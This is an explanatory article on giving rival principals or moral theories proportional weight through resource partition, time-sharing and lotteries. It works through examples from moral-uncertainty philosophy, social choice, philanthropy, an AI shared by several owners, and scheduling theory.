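# Resource partition, time-sharing and lotteries as ways of giving rival principals proportional weight

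## What a proportional weight is, and three ways to read it

When several people, groups or moral theories have claims on what an agent does, proportional weighting gives each influence in proportion to its claim. The agent may be a person, a company, a city council or an AI system. If a claim comes to 30 per cent, the agent can give the claimant 30 per cent of its resources, full control 30 per cent of the time, or a 30 per cent chance of full control, decided by a draw. Philosophers discuss the idea as a response to moral doubt. It also belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. More recently, researchers have taken it up in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

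### Principals and weights

A principal is a person, group or moral theory on whose behalf an agent acts. AI companies already use the word. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, the operators who build products on its model Claude, and the end users as Claude's principals. Principals can want incompatible things. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the more principals one counts, the less their preferences overlap, and for humanity as a whole the overlap is effectively empty.

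*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a simple version of the problem, in which two or more individuals, companies or states are considering building or buying an agent together. Before they commit, they want to know how much it will prioritise each of them. A weight expresses this as the fraction of the say that a principal can claim, and the fractions add up to one. The definition leaves open how to set the fractions, so co-owners might go by what each paid, while citizens might insist on equal ones. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that the weights in any real compromise track power, roughly each side's chance of winning if the parties fought instead.

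One person can face the same problem. Someone unsure about ethics might have 60 per cent credence (degree of belief) in one moral theory and 40 per cent in another. The theories are then the principals, and the credences are their weights. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagined a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as though each option's chance of being chosen were proportional to its votes.

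A simpler policy, called My Favorite Theory, is to follow only the theory that seems most likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists objections to it. A person with 49 per cent credence that some animal species matters morally would be free to do it massive harm for a slight human benefit. And if theories are distinguished finely enough, a person may have less than 1 per cent credence in the favourite and still have to follow it in every decision. Proportional weighting avoids the second objection, at least where the near-identical theories recommend the same thing. If sixty variants with 1 per cent credence each all favour one charity, that charity gets 60 per cent of the money.

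The two cases differ in one way: people with different aims need not be mistaken about anything, while at most one of several rival moral theories is true. A morally uncertain person can therefore treat the choice as a bet on which theory is true, as they would under the main competitor to proportional weighting.

### Why a weighted sum gives everything to the majority

The alternative to proportional weighting is the weighted sum, which scores every option by each principal's standards, multiplies each score by that principal's weight, adds the results and selects the option with the highest total. Philosophers who apply this method to moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. The weighted sum uses the same weights as proportional weighting but usually doesn't share things out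 in the same proportions.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show this with a case they call Torn Up. Jane is giving away her fortune. One moral theory implies that the money should go to deworming pills for distant children, and another that it should go to local soup kitchens. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in the deworming theory, which rates a dollar for deworming as five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens. Jane has 40 per cent credence in the soup-kitchen theory, which reverses the ratio. Let d be the percentage of the fortune that goes to deworming. The donation is then worth

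- 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d according to the deworming theory;
- d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d according to the soup-kitchen theory.

The weighted sum is 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. It rises with every extra percentage point for deworming, so Jane should give everything to deworming, which scores 340. The 60/40 split that Kaczmarek and colleagues find intuitive scores 308.

Any credence above one half gives the same result as 60 per cent. With credence p in the deworming theory, each percentage point moved to deworming adds 4(2p − 1) to the total, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. Deworming therefore gets all the money at 51 per cent credence and none at 49 per cent. The total rises or falls in a straight line as money moves, so it is highest when one side gets everything, and the weights determine only which side that is.

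The result depends on the stakes as well as the weights. If the soup-kitchen theory rated its own charity ten times as good, instead of five, the total would be 460 − 1.2d, and all the money would go to soup kitchens even though that theory has only 40 per cent credence. Such sums need a common scale on which to compare rival theories, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. Some proposed repairs rescale the theories to give each a say proportional to its probability, but the result is still a weighted sum. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. If the worst split scores 0 and the best scores 1 for both of Jane's theories, the total becomes 0.4 + 0.002d, and all the money again goes to deworming.

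A weighted sum can produce a split if each further dollar does less good than the last, but the split will match the weights only by coincidence. Suppose each theory assigned value only to its own charity. If that value grew with the logarithm of the money the charity received, the best split would be exactly 60/40. If it grew with the square root, the best split would be about 69/31.

A case like Torn Up arises in machine learning. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers and two groups of evaluators, one slightly larger than the other. Plain RLHF picks the larger group's answer every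 time, so a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch the model entirely to the other answer. The paper proposes a proportionality requirement to fix this. The probability that the model gives a group's favourite answer, divided by the group's share of the population, must never fall below some positive number. A ratio of one means perfect proportion.

The flip is not very bad for Jane. At 51 per cent credence, the weighted sum runs from 296 (all to soup kitchens) to 304 (all to deworming), so a wrong choice loses little by that measure. This reply is much weaker for separate people, because the group on the losing side of a 51/49 division gets nothing, and a high total does not compensate them.

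Defenders of the weighted sum can also appeal to a theorem of John Harsanyi's. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another. As Critch and Russell explain, when the principals agree about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Every split in Torn Up is Pareto-optimal, because any change helps one theory's score and hurts the other's. The 60/40 split, for example, maximises the sum that gives each theory a weight of one half. So Jane can divide the money by credence without contradicting Harsanyi's theorem, provided the weights in the sum need not equal the credences.

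Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail when principals disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Both prefer a bet that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from a certain half. No fixed-weight sum of their utilities can reproduce that bet.

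The positive case for proportional shares rests largely on the intuition about Torn Up and on existing practice. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. They concede that Torn Up is a favorable case, in which the two charities do not affect each other and both theories regard the decision as unusually important. Unlike many moral choices, money can also be divided finely. A practical advantage of proportional division is that nobody has to compare a unit of value in one theory with a unit in another.

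### One mixture, three readings

Social choice theory has an exact version of the idea. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) models a group of n people who each like or dislike each of several public outcomes. The group chooses a mixture, which gives each outcome a fraction so that the fractions add up to one. A person's utility is the total fraction given to outcomes they like. If a public television channel shows 50 per cent news, 30 per cent sport and 20 per cent films, a viewer who likes only sport and films has a utility of 0.5.

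The fractions can be probabilities in a draw, shares of time or shares of a budget, and the mathematics is the same. *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* (2020) gives the examples of a radio station that divides airtime between genres of music and a town whose residents vote on how to spend public money. In both, a genre's or project's probability of winning can also be read as its share of the airtime or budget.

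Aziz and colleagues use two fairness conditions. Individual fair share requires that each of the n voters have a utility of at least 1/n. The idea is that each voter owns an equal share of the decision and would use it on something they like. Unanimous fair share extends this guarantee to groups with identical tastes, requiring each member's utility to be at least the group's fraction of the population. If 10 per cent of voters like exactly the same things, they must like the outcome at least 10 per cent of the time.

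A mixture can satisfy individual fair share but violate unanimous fair share. Suppose nine voters like only news and one likes only films. Half news and half films satisfies individual fair share, because everybody gets 0.5 and the floor is 0.1. It violates unanimous fair share, because the nine news voters can claim 0.9. Only a mixture of 90% news and 10% films satisfies both.

The model can handle unequal weights by treating each principal as a bloc of identical voters. A principal with a weight of 30 per cent counts as 30 voters in every hundred, and unanimous fair share then guarantees that outcomes it likes make up at least 30 per cent of the mixture. This weighted guarantee, "fair share" for short, is the precise definition of a proportional weight. It sets only a minimum, so many mixtures may satisfy it, and choosing among them raises questions about incentives that the definition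 does not settle.

The three readings share the same mathematics but differ in practice. Some procedures draw a random order of voters and let each in turn narrow down the options. A lottery needs only one such draw. Setting time shares or a budget this way requires averaging over every possible order, and ten voters can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The aims also differ, as Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*. People who divide a budget want to spread it so that every voter gets something. A lottery ends with a single winner, and its designers have reason to minimize chance so that the voters' preferences decide as much as possible.

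### Three principals and one AI

Suppose three principals, A, B and C, have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. They share an AI that has 100 units of resources a year for ten years. Each principal has its own project and places no value on the others' projects.

Resource partition permanently gives each principal a share of the resources equal to its weight. Time-sharing gives the principals turns at full control in proportion to their weights. A single lottery uses one random draw to give one principal full control permanently, with each principal's chance of winning equal to its weight.

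| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource partition | 50 units every year | 30 units every year | 20 units every year |
| Time-sharing | 100 units in each of five years | 100 units in each of three years | 100 units in each of two years |
| Single lottery | 50% chance of 100 units in all ten years | 30% chance of the same | 20% chance of the same |
| Expected total over ten years | 500 units | 300 units | 200 units |

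The bottom row holds for all three methods. B's 300 units are 30 × 10 under partition, 100 × 3 under time-sharing and 0.3 × 1,000 under the lottery. Maximizing a weighted sum of the units each principal receives would give all 1,000 to A.

If B and C liked the same project, a mixture with half on A's project and half on the shared one would give all three principals 50 per cent. That is well above B's and C's fair shares, and A loses nothing.

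A fourth method, division by subject, gives each principal control of some kinds of decision at all times and none of the others. It has no row in the table because subjects have no natural unit, so it is hard to know what 30 per cent of an AI's kinds of decision would be.

### When the three readings agree

When the three methods give each principal the same expected units, they are also worth the same to every principal if value is proportional to share, the shares do not interact, and it does not matter whether a principal's share comes early or late. If any of these conditions fails, the methods can differ in value even though the expected units are equal.

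Let v(x) be the value that a principal gets in one year from a fraction x of the AI, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. Under partition, a principal with weight w gets v(w) every year. Under time-sharing, it gets 1 in a fraction w of the years and 0 in the others, which averages w. Under the lottery, it has probability w of getting 1 every year, so its expected value is w per year. Partition therefore matches the other two only if v(w) = w. *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's essay on how people with different values might divide the future, uses the term "non-discounting and linear-in-resources" for the views that fit this description most closely. On these views, twice the resources are twice as good, however much one already has and whenever they arrive.

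Many aims are not like that. If value grows with the square root of resources, C's 20 units a year yield about 45 per cent of the value of full control, compared with an average of 20 per cent from turns or a draw. A and B also gain from partition. With increasing returns, turns and a draw do better than partition. Tomasik imagines an agent for which the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the available matter, a guaranteed half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50 per cent chance of all of it is worth M²/2 in expectation. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

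Time-sharing matches the lottery in this calculation only because v measures value within a single year. If a principal instead wants to build one thing that takes 250 units in total, and can carry unfinished work forward, time-sharing matches partition. Under either, B gets 300 units and is certain to finish, whereas the lottery gives it only a 30 per cent chance. C gets 200 units and never finishes, so it would do better with the lottery's one-in-five chance of getting everything.

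The lottery is proportional almost by definition. Critch and Russell assume that an agent can choose at random between policies at the start and then follow the one chosen. The expected utility of doing so is the average of the policies' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, whatever the projects or resources involved. This requires principals who judge a gamble by its expected utility. Even they may not find two options equally attractive when both offer the same expected amount of resources. If a principal would give up some resources to avoid the draw, resources have diminishing returns for it.

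Shares of a divided resource can interact in ways that do more harm than diminishing returns. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Mining Safari, rising water threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and there is time to block only one shaft fully with bricks. The decision-maker has equal credence in a theory that counts all the animals alike and a theory that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The equal-status theory favours the canaries by 20 to 10, and the hierarchical theory favours the giraffes by 10 to 5. Splitting the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills every animal, so an even partition scores zero on both theories. A coin toss averages 15 on the equal-status theory and 7.5 on the hierarchical one. Blocking neither shaft saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, which scores 18 and 9 respectively and so beats the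 coin toss on both theories.

Shares can also complement each other. Forethought describes "hybrid goods", which serve two views with the same resources. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might together create a society that is both blissful and wise, and each would get far more from it than from half the resources. None of the three methods produces such an option by itself, which is one reason some philosophers add bargaining between theories. The model in *Fair mixing* excludes both kinds of interaction because it only adds up the fractions assigned to the outcomes that a person likes.

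The condition on timing matters mainly for turns. Suppose a unit is worth 10 per cent less with each year that passes. B's 30 units a year are then worth about 195 first-year units over the decade, and the lottery has the same expected worth. Three turns at the start are worth 271 and three at the end only 130, although B controls the AI for 30 per cent of the time in both cases. If B discounts the future in this way and A and C do not, B can go first without making A or C worse off.

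## Splitting the resources

Under resource partition, each principal owns a share of the AI's resources proportional to its weight. In the three-principal example, B owns 30 of the AI's 100 units every year, and A and C have no say in how B uses them. Philosophers have developed the method most fully for moral uncertainty. Kaczmarek and two colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. Lloyd, one of those colleagues, had already proposed a similar property rights theory in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), which likens moral doubt to the economic problem of scarcity. A donor with unlimited money could fund the best charity under every theory and would not have to choose between them.

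### Endow, spend, trade

Both versions ask the decision-maker to imagine a representative for each moral theory, someone who is certain that the theory is true and ranks outcomes exactly as it does. The first step is to give each representative a share of the decision-maker's resources, including time and money, equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Each representative gets a fraction of Kathleen's savings and the same fraction of the working hours. If Kathleen starts out in debt, the representatives divide the debt and have to pay it off before they can donate anything.

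The representatives then spend their shares as they like. In Jane's choice between deworming and soup kitchens, no further step is needed. Partition differs sharply from the weighted sum because a theory with little credence gets little money, however much is at stake if the theory is true. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a donor with 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries ought to give a large part of their wealth to the poor. The weighted sum favours following Singer anyway, because so many lives are at stake if he is right. Under partition, the donor gives away roughly 10 per cent of their resources.

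The last step is voluntary trade. Representatives may make contracts about how to use their shares, and they sign only if both sides gain. Lloyd's example has two theories with equal credence and two budgets of 100 units, one now and one later. The first budget can buy only goods D and E, and the second only E and F. One theory values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, while the other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If the representatives split each budget evenly and don't trade, they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 750 to each theory. If the representative who favors D takes the whole first budget and the one who favors F takes the whole second, they buy 100 units of D and 100 of F, which is worth 1,100 to each theory.

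Trade requires each party to have something the other wants. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved for a dream car and gets a letter asking for the money to save a child's life. George mostly believes a common-sense theory that permits him to donate the money or buy the car, but he has some credence in Singer's view. Singer's representative would welcome a deal, but the common-sense representative is indifferent to how the money is spent and so can't gain from one. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or give only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car.

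Contracts also have to allow for changes of mind. Suppose one theory's representative gives up resources today in return for resources next year, and by then the decision-maker has mostly stopped believing that theory. Lloyd thinks the theory's claim should shrink, and proposes reworking the whole sequence of past deals using the new credences. That makes sense for theories, because no one is wronged when a decision-maker stops believing one, but a co-owner of an AI who had given up resources in advance would expect the contract to stand.

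### Procreation, worked through

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a case called Procreation to show why spending alone is not enough. Jane is giving away her life savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good because it adds to total happiness, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, which leads to two extra births, a contraception initiative, which leads to two fewer, or the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. The nets have some value under both theories, but much less than each theory's first choice.

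Let f, c and m be the fractions of the savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The paper scores the results as follows, where CW1 is choiceworthiness for the total utilitarian and CW2 for the anti-natalist:

- CW1 = 10f − 10c + 3m
- CW2 = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite, f and c are both 0.5 and m is 0. Both scores are then 5 − 5 + 0 = 0. The two initiatives cancel out, so Jane's money achieves nothing by either theory's standards.

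Neither representative can end the stalemate alone. If the utilitarian representative switches to nets while the other keeps funding contraception, CW1 falls to −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which is worse than the stalemate. Each does best by funding its own initiative whatever the other does, although both prefer the nets to the stalemate. A binding contract solves this problem by letting each switch on condition that the other does.

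Many contracts would give both sides more than zero, so the theory needs a rule for choosing one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over the disagreement point, the outcome if they make no deal. The product favours even gains. An option that gives each side a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 scores 12, although the total gain is 8 in both cases.

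In Procreation the disagreement point is the even split between fertility and contraception, worth 0 to both, so the quantity to maximise is simply CW1 × CW2. Multiplied out, it is

9m² − 100(f − c)².

The first term is largest when m is 1, and the second is zero when f equals c. Both conditions hold when all the money goes to nets, so each theory scores 3 and the product is 9. A deal with 10 per cent for fertility and 90 per cent for nets would give scores of 3.7 and 1.7, a product of about 6.3.

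John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Changing the units or the zero point of anyone's scores makes no difference.
- No other available option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
- Bargainers in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that the rule would not have chosen changes nothing.

The condition about units matters a lot here. Kaczmarek and colleagues multiply every anti-natalist score by ten, as if ten times as much were at stake under that theory. The product also grows tenfold, so the nets still win. With the original scores and equal credences, the weighted sum equals 3m and also recommends nets. But after the rescaling it becomes −45f + 45c + 16.5m, and all the money goes to contraception.

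Suppose instead that Jane has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism. The disagreement point is then f = 0.6 and c = 0.4, which scores 2 for the utilitarian and −2 for the anti-natalist. The Nash solution puts about 88 per cent into nets and 12 per cent into fertility, for scores of roughly 3.8 and 1.4. In this version, credences affect the outcome only through the endowments. A representative with more credence starts from a better position but has no more bargaining power, because the Nash product treats both gains alike.

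Plant points out that very unequal shares can prevent a compromise. If one representative has £1,000 and its opponent has £1, the richer one may accept £1 of opposition rather than move all its money to a third cause. Even then, if opposing pounds cancel exactly, the two can make a small deal in which each moves £1 from the fight to something they both value.

Lloyd's earlier paper uses a different rule to choose between contracts, because the Nash solution requires bargainers who judge a gamble by its expected value, and some moral theories give extra weight to the worst outcome. The rule, Position Maximin, starts from a list of deals that waste nothing and leave nobody worse off than no deal would. Each representative's score for a deal is the fraction of deals on the list that they like no better than that one, and the rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. In the 60/40 version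 of Procreation, it puts about 85 per cent into nets, which is close to the Nash result.

The choice of disagreement point can matter more than the choice of rule. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier applied Nash bargaining to moral doubt, considered a lottery for control as one possible fallback. Lloyd objects that a lottery penalises caution. Suppose a theory with 60 per cent credence wants money for global health, and regards a guaranteed 36 per cent of the budget as no worse than a 60 per cent chance of all of it. If the fallback is the lottery, the theory's representative settles for only about half the budget. If the representative already owns 60 per cent of the budget, it keeps that full share.

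### Worldview diversification in philanthropy

The best-known attempt to divide money this way comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a funder that directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its policy, worldview diversification, divides resources between several "worldviews". Each worldview is a set of moral values and debatable beliefs about facts and methods that favours a certain kind of giving.

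The funder's original case for the policy was only partly about moral doubt. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) relied heavily on diminishing returns, guessing that in some causes ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If one of ten worldviews does 5 units of good with a tenth of the budget and the other nine do 1 unit each, putting the whole budget into the best one yields 10 units, while spreading it evenly yields 14. But this calculation puts all ten worldviews on one scale and adds up the results, so it is a weighted-sum argument, and the split it recommends need not match anybody's credences. Plant similarly distinguishes diversifying because returns diminish, which someone certain of a single theory might do, from diversifying because one is unsure which theory is right.

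Karnofsky had a second argument that comes closer to proportional weighting. It supposes that people with different values make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish. On Karnofsky's guess about returns, the rich person gives up about half of the good they could have done by their own standards, and everyone else gains far more. But Karnofsky said explicitly that the policy didn't mean an even split, and did not specify what the shares should be.

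In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving now calls moral pluralism the most compelling reason for the policy, and argues that there may be no shared scale for comparing worldviews. It lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The funder generally sets their shares by how credible or well supported it finds each one, but says it has no precise formula. It also limits the policy to large sums, and thinks a smaller donor can reasonably stick to one area.

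Allocations also change for other reasons. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that focuses on global health, and it later raised the figure to $1 billion. It explained that it made the one-off increase because it expected much more funding for such work in future and because good opportunities lacked money. Neither reason involves finding the global health worldview more credible. Coefficient Giving's practice supports the general idea of splitting resources between moral views, but it does not test exact proportionality.

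A funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year can also miss a swap that benefits both causes, as Sempere (2023) shows in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. If one cause has unusually good opportunities this year and another will have them next year, moving money to the first now and to the second later does more for both. Lloyd's two budgets are an example, producing 750 units of value under fixed shares and 1,100 after the swap. Sempere suggests letting causes trade funding across years. The alternative is to drop fixed shares, estimate how much good each cause does on one scale, and fund them until the last dollar given to each does equal good. A funder that thinks no such scale exists can only allow trades.

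### When the resources will not divide

Working life is harder to divide than money. Plant doubts that anyone can have much success spending 60 per cent of a career on international development and 40 per cent on AI safety research. Trade can often solve this problem, with one representative taking the whole career and the other getting a larger share of the donations. In Lloyd's version, Kathleen can do climate research only full-time, so the representative who favours it has to buy all the other's working hours. If that representative can't afford them, Kathleen works as a software developer instead, and the representatives divide her earnings in proportion to credence.

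The same repair works for a shared AI. Suppose B's project achieves nothing in any year when it gets fewer than 40 units. B's 30 units a year are then useless, even though B is owed exactly 30 per cent of the AI. B and C together own half the AI, or 50 units a year, and they can trade units so that they take turns using all 50. If B takes six years of the decade and C takes four, B still gets 300 units and C still gets 200. B's project can now succeed, and C loses nothing if it doesn't mind when its units arrive.

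### Goals that can coexist

Dividing the resources achieves proportionality only if the outcomes can be divided too. B's 30 units must get B about 30 per cent of what it wants, and A and C must not spoil that with their 70. Many goals meet this condition, and for some of them B would get much more than 30 per cent.

Forethought gives the example of a future society in which most people have fairly ordinary ethical views and would be content with a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want.

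Partition followed by trade can produce that arrangement, though partition alone doesn't. Suppose the majority has 90 per cent of the weight and places 99 per cent of its value on the Milky Way, while the utilitarians have 10 per cent of the weight and value every galaxy in proportion to its resources. Dividing every galaxy 90/10 gives the majority 90 per cent of what it values and the utilitarians 10 per cent. If the utilitarians then trade their tenth of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, the majority gets 99 per cent of what it values and the utilitarians get almost 100.

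Principals gain from trading resources when they want different things. Forethought lists several differences that make trade possible, such as preferences for particular places, impatience and attitudes to risk. It expects much smaller gains between principals who always want more resources, regardless of place or time, because any galaxy one gets is unavailable to the other. Similar values can leave less room for trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different deities, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

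Still, partition serves Annie and Bob fairly well. Each can build temples with their own share and gets a proportional amount of what they want, although trade can't improve on the result. That changes if Annie regards Bob's temples as blasphemy.

### Goals about what happens anywhere

Some principals care about what happens on other people's shares. An opponent of animal suffering, for example, objects to it no matter who owns the farm. For such a principal, a partition also funds what they oppose.

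Suppose C gains one unit of value from each unit it spends and loses one for each unit A spends on its own project. C has 20 units a year and A has 50, so partition leaves C at 20 − 50 = −30. C would be better off if the AI didn't exist, even though C's share of the resources exactly matches its weight.

Defenders reply that C can give A resources to do something else. Suppose A has an alternative project that C doesn't mind, and each unit spent on it is worth 0.8 to A instead of 1. If C hands over 12.5 units, A can put 62.5 units into the alternative and still get 50 units of value. C is left with 7.5 units and no harm, compared with −30 without the deal. If C hands over slightly more, both gain. The deal works because A loses little by switching. Forethought expects the same for digital beings: if improving their welfare takes few resources, a minority who care about it can bargain for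 a great deal of improvement, even though most people don't care.

The reply has two limits. First, C gives up more than 60 per cent of its endowment to stop a harm, and only the remainder goes to its own project. Whether that is fair depends on whether A was entitled to do the harm, which the weights don't settle. Second, the deal fails if A's alternative is too poor. Each unit C gives A is one that C can no longer use and that A could spend on the original project. With these numbers, if the alternative is worth half a unit or less to A, no transfer helps C without hurting A.

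Two theories cannot gain from trade when their goals are exact opposites. If the malaria nets are removed from Procreation, CW2 is always the negative of CW1, so any change that helps one theory hurts the other by the same amount. With equal credences, Jane's savings achieve nothing. With a 60/40 division, fertility wins by 20 percentage points, and the anti-natalist theory scores −2 despite receiving 40 per cent of the money. It would have scored 0 if Jane had spent nothing. Trade worked in the original case because both theories happened to value the nets.

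This weakness matters for proposals to divide space between value systems. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a future in which groups hold territories roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If one group uses its territory in the best possible way and the others waste theirs, the value of the future is proportional to that group's share. If the others create suffering, the total value can easily be negative. On some views, a good territory can't compensate for a terrible one, because extra resources can do only a limited amount of good but unlimited harm. Someone who holds such a view would care much more about banning certain uses everywhere than about having a larger territory.

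### Laws, climates and other shared facts

Rival principals can't each have their own version of the climate, or of a ban that applies everywhere. Some laws can be divided by territory, as when each group writes its own rules about property or marriage and doesn't mind what its neighbours do, but others can't. Forethought discusses whether to form a strong world government once small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. In its example, the government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. A principal with a 30 per cent share couldn't remove the risk by forming that government only on its own land, because terrorists in any territory threaten people in all of them.

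Principals who disagree about the climate could compromise on an intermediate temperature. But giving each principal a share of the resources doesn't give it a matching share of influence over the temperature. Suppose warming the planet by one degree costs a tenth as much as cooling it by one degree. A principal with 10 per cent of the resources who wants a warmer planet can then more than undo everyone else's efforts to cool it. If the principals bargain, that outcome is their disagreement point, so any deal has to leave the principal who wants warming at least as well off as it would be without a deal.

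Lloyd argues that markets can handle conflicts over conduct as well as over scarce goods. If I know something embarrassing about you and want to gossip about it, you can pay me to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and I will sign if I value the money more than the gossip. This works because I already have a legal right to gossip. If you had a right to my silence, I would have to pay you. Before principals can trade over a shared climate or a shared law, they also need a rule that settles who holds the initial right, and giving a principal a weight of 30 per cent doesn't settle that.

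Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a runaway trolley. The decision-maker can save two strangers by pushing a man called George to his death, and has 10 per cent credence in a theory that says to push and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The push can't be divided in proportion to those credences. Even dangling George's legs over the track, if that somehow saved one stranger, would violate his rights completely. The theories' representatives can't strike a deal either, because one wants the push to be as likely as possible and the other as unlikely as possible. For choices like this, one version of the Moral Marketplace Theory uses a lottery instead of dividing resources.

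## Taking turns and dividing decisions by subject

Many decisions that principals cannot split recur, so the principals can share them by taking turns. In the three-principal example, time-sharing gives A five of the ten years, B three and C two, but does not set their order. A could take all its years first, or the principals could alternate. If C's two years come last, C gets nothing until year nine.

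### Building a proportional schedule

Computer scientists ran into this problem because many programs have to share one processor. Waldspurger and Weihl's *Stride Scheduling* (1995) gives a simple rule for it. Each program holds a number of tickets equal to its weight. Its stride, the wait between its turns, is inversely proportional to its tickets, so a program with twice as many tickets waits half as long. Its pass is a running number that marks when its next turn is due. The scheduler gives each turn to the program with the lowest pass, then adds that program's stride to its pass. A fixed order settles ties.

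The same rule works for principals. If A, B and C have weights of 5, 3 and 2, dividing 30 by each weight gives strides of 6, 10 and 15. Each principal's pass starts equal to its stride, and ties go to A first, then B, then C.

| Year | A's pass | B's pass | C's pass | Who gets the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 | A |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 15 | B |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 15 | A |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | 15 | C |
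| 5 | 18 | 20 | 30 | A |
| 6 | 24 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 7 | 24 | 30 | 30 | A |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 30 | A |
| 9 | 36 | 30 | 30 | B |
| 10 | 36 | 40 | 30 | C |

The order is A B A C A B A A B C. After year ten the passes are 36, 40 and 45, each 30 higher than at the start, so the same order repeats as long as the weights don't change.

If a weight changes partway through, as a credence might when new evidence arrives, the scheduler rescales the remaining wait. For example, if C's pass is 6 ahead of the scheduler's current position and C's weight doubles, C's wait falls to 3. The scheduler doesn't revise past turns, which makes this simpler than Lloyd's proposal to rework a whole history of deals whenever credences change.

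Waldspurger and Weihl show that the turns taken by any two principals stay within one turn of the right ratio, however long the schedule runs. The error across the whole group can be much larger. Suppose one principal has half the weight and a hundred others share the other half equally. The large principal's stride is a hundredth of everyone else's, so it takes the first 99 turns in a row, about twice its share. Waldspurger and Weihl reduce this error with a version that applies the rule first to groups of programs and then within each group.

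### The chairman assignment problem

Mathematicians have asked how closely a schedule can keep each party to its proportional share after every turn, not just at the end. Harald Niederreiter posed the question in 1972. Robert Tijdeman later framed it as a union of states choosing a chairman every year, as Berthé, Carton and colleagues recount in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem* (2024). At all times, the number of chairmen each state has supplied should be in proportion to its weight. With a weight of 30 per cent, B is due 1.2 turns after four years, so if it has had one turn, it is 0.2 of a turn behind.

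Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, trace how the answer improved. Niederreiter's first result allowed gaps of up to m − 1 turns among m states. By 1973 Tijdeman had shown that a gap of one turn is always enough, and H. G. Meijer had found the exact limit:

1 − 1/(2m − 2).

That is half a turn for two principals, three-quarters of a turn for three and about 0.94 of a turn for ten. It stays below one turn for any number of principals, however long they continue taking turns.

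With three principals, no rule can guarantee that the gap between the turns each has had and the turns each is due will always stay below three-quarters of a turn. Suppose X, Y and Z have weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent in the first year, and 50, 50 and 0 per cent in the second. If X or Y takes the first year, that principal is immediately 0.75 of a turn ahead. If Z takes it, X and Y are each due 0.75 of a turn by the end of the second year, but only one of them can have had a turn, so at least one is 0.75 of a turn behind.

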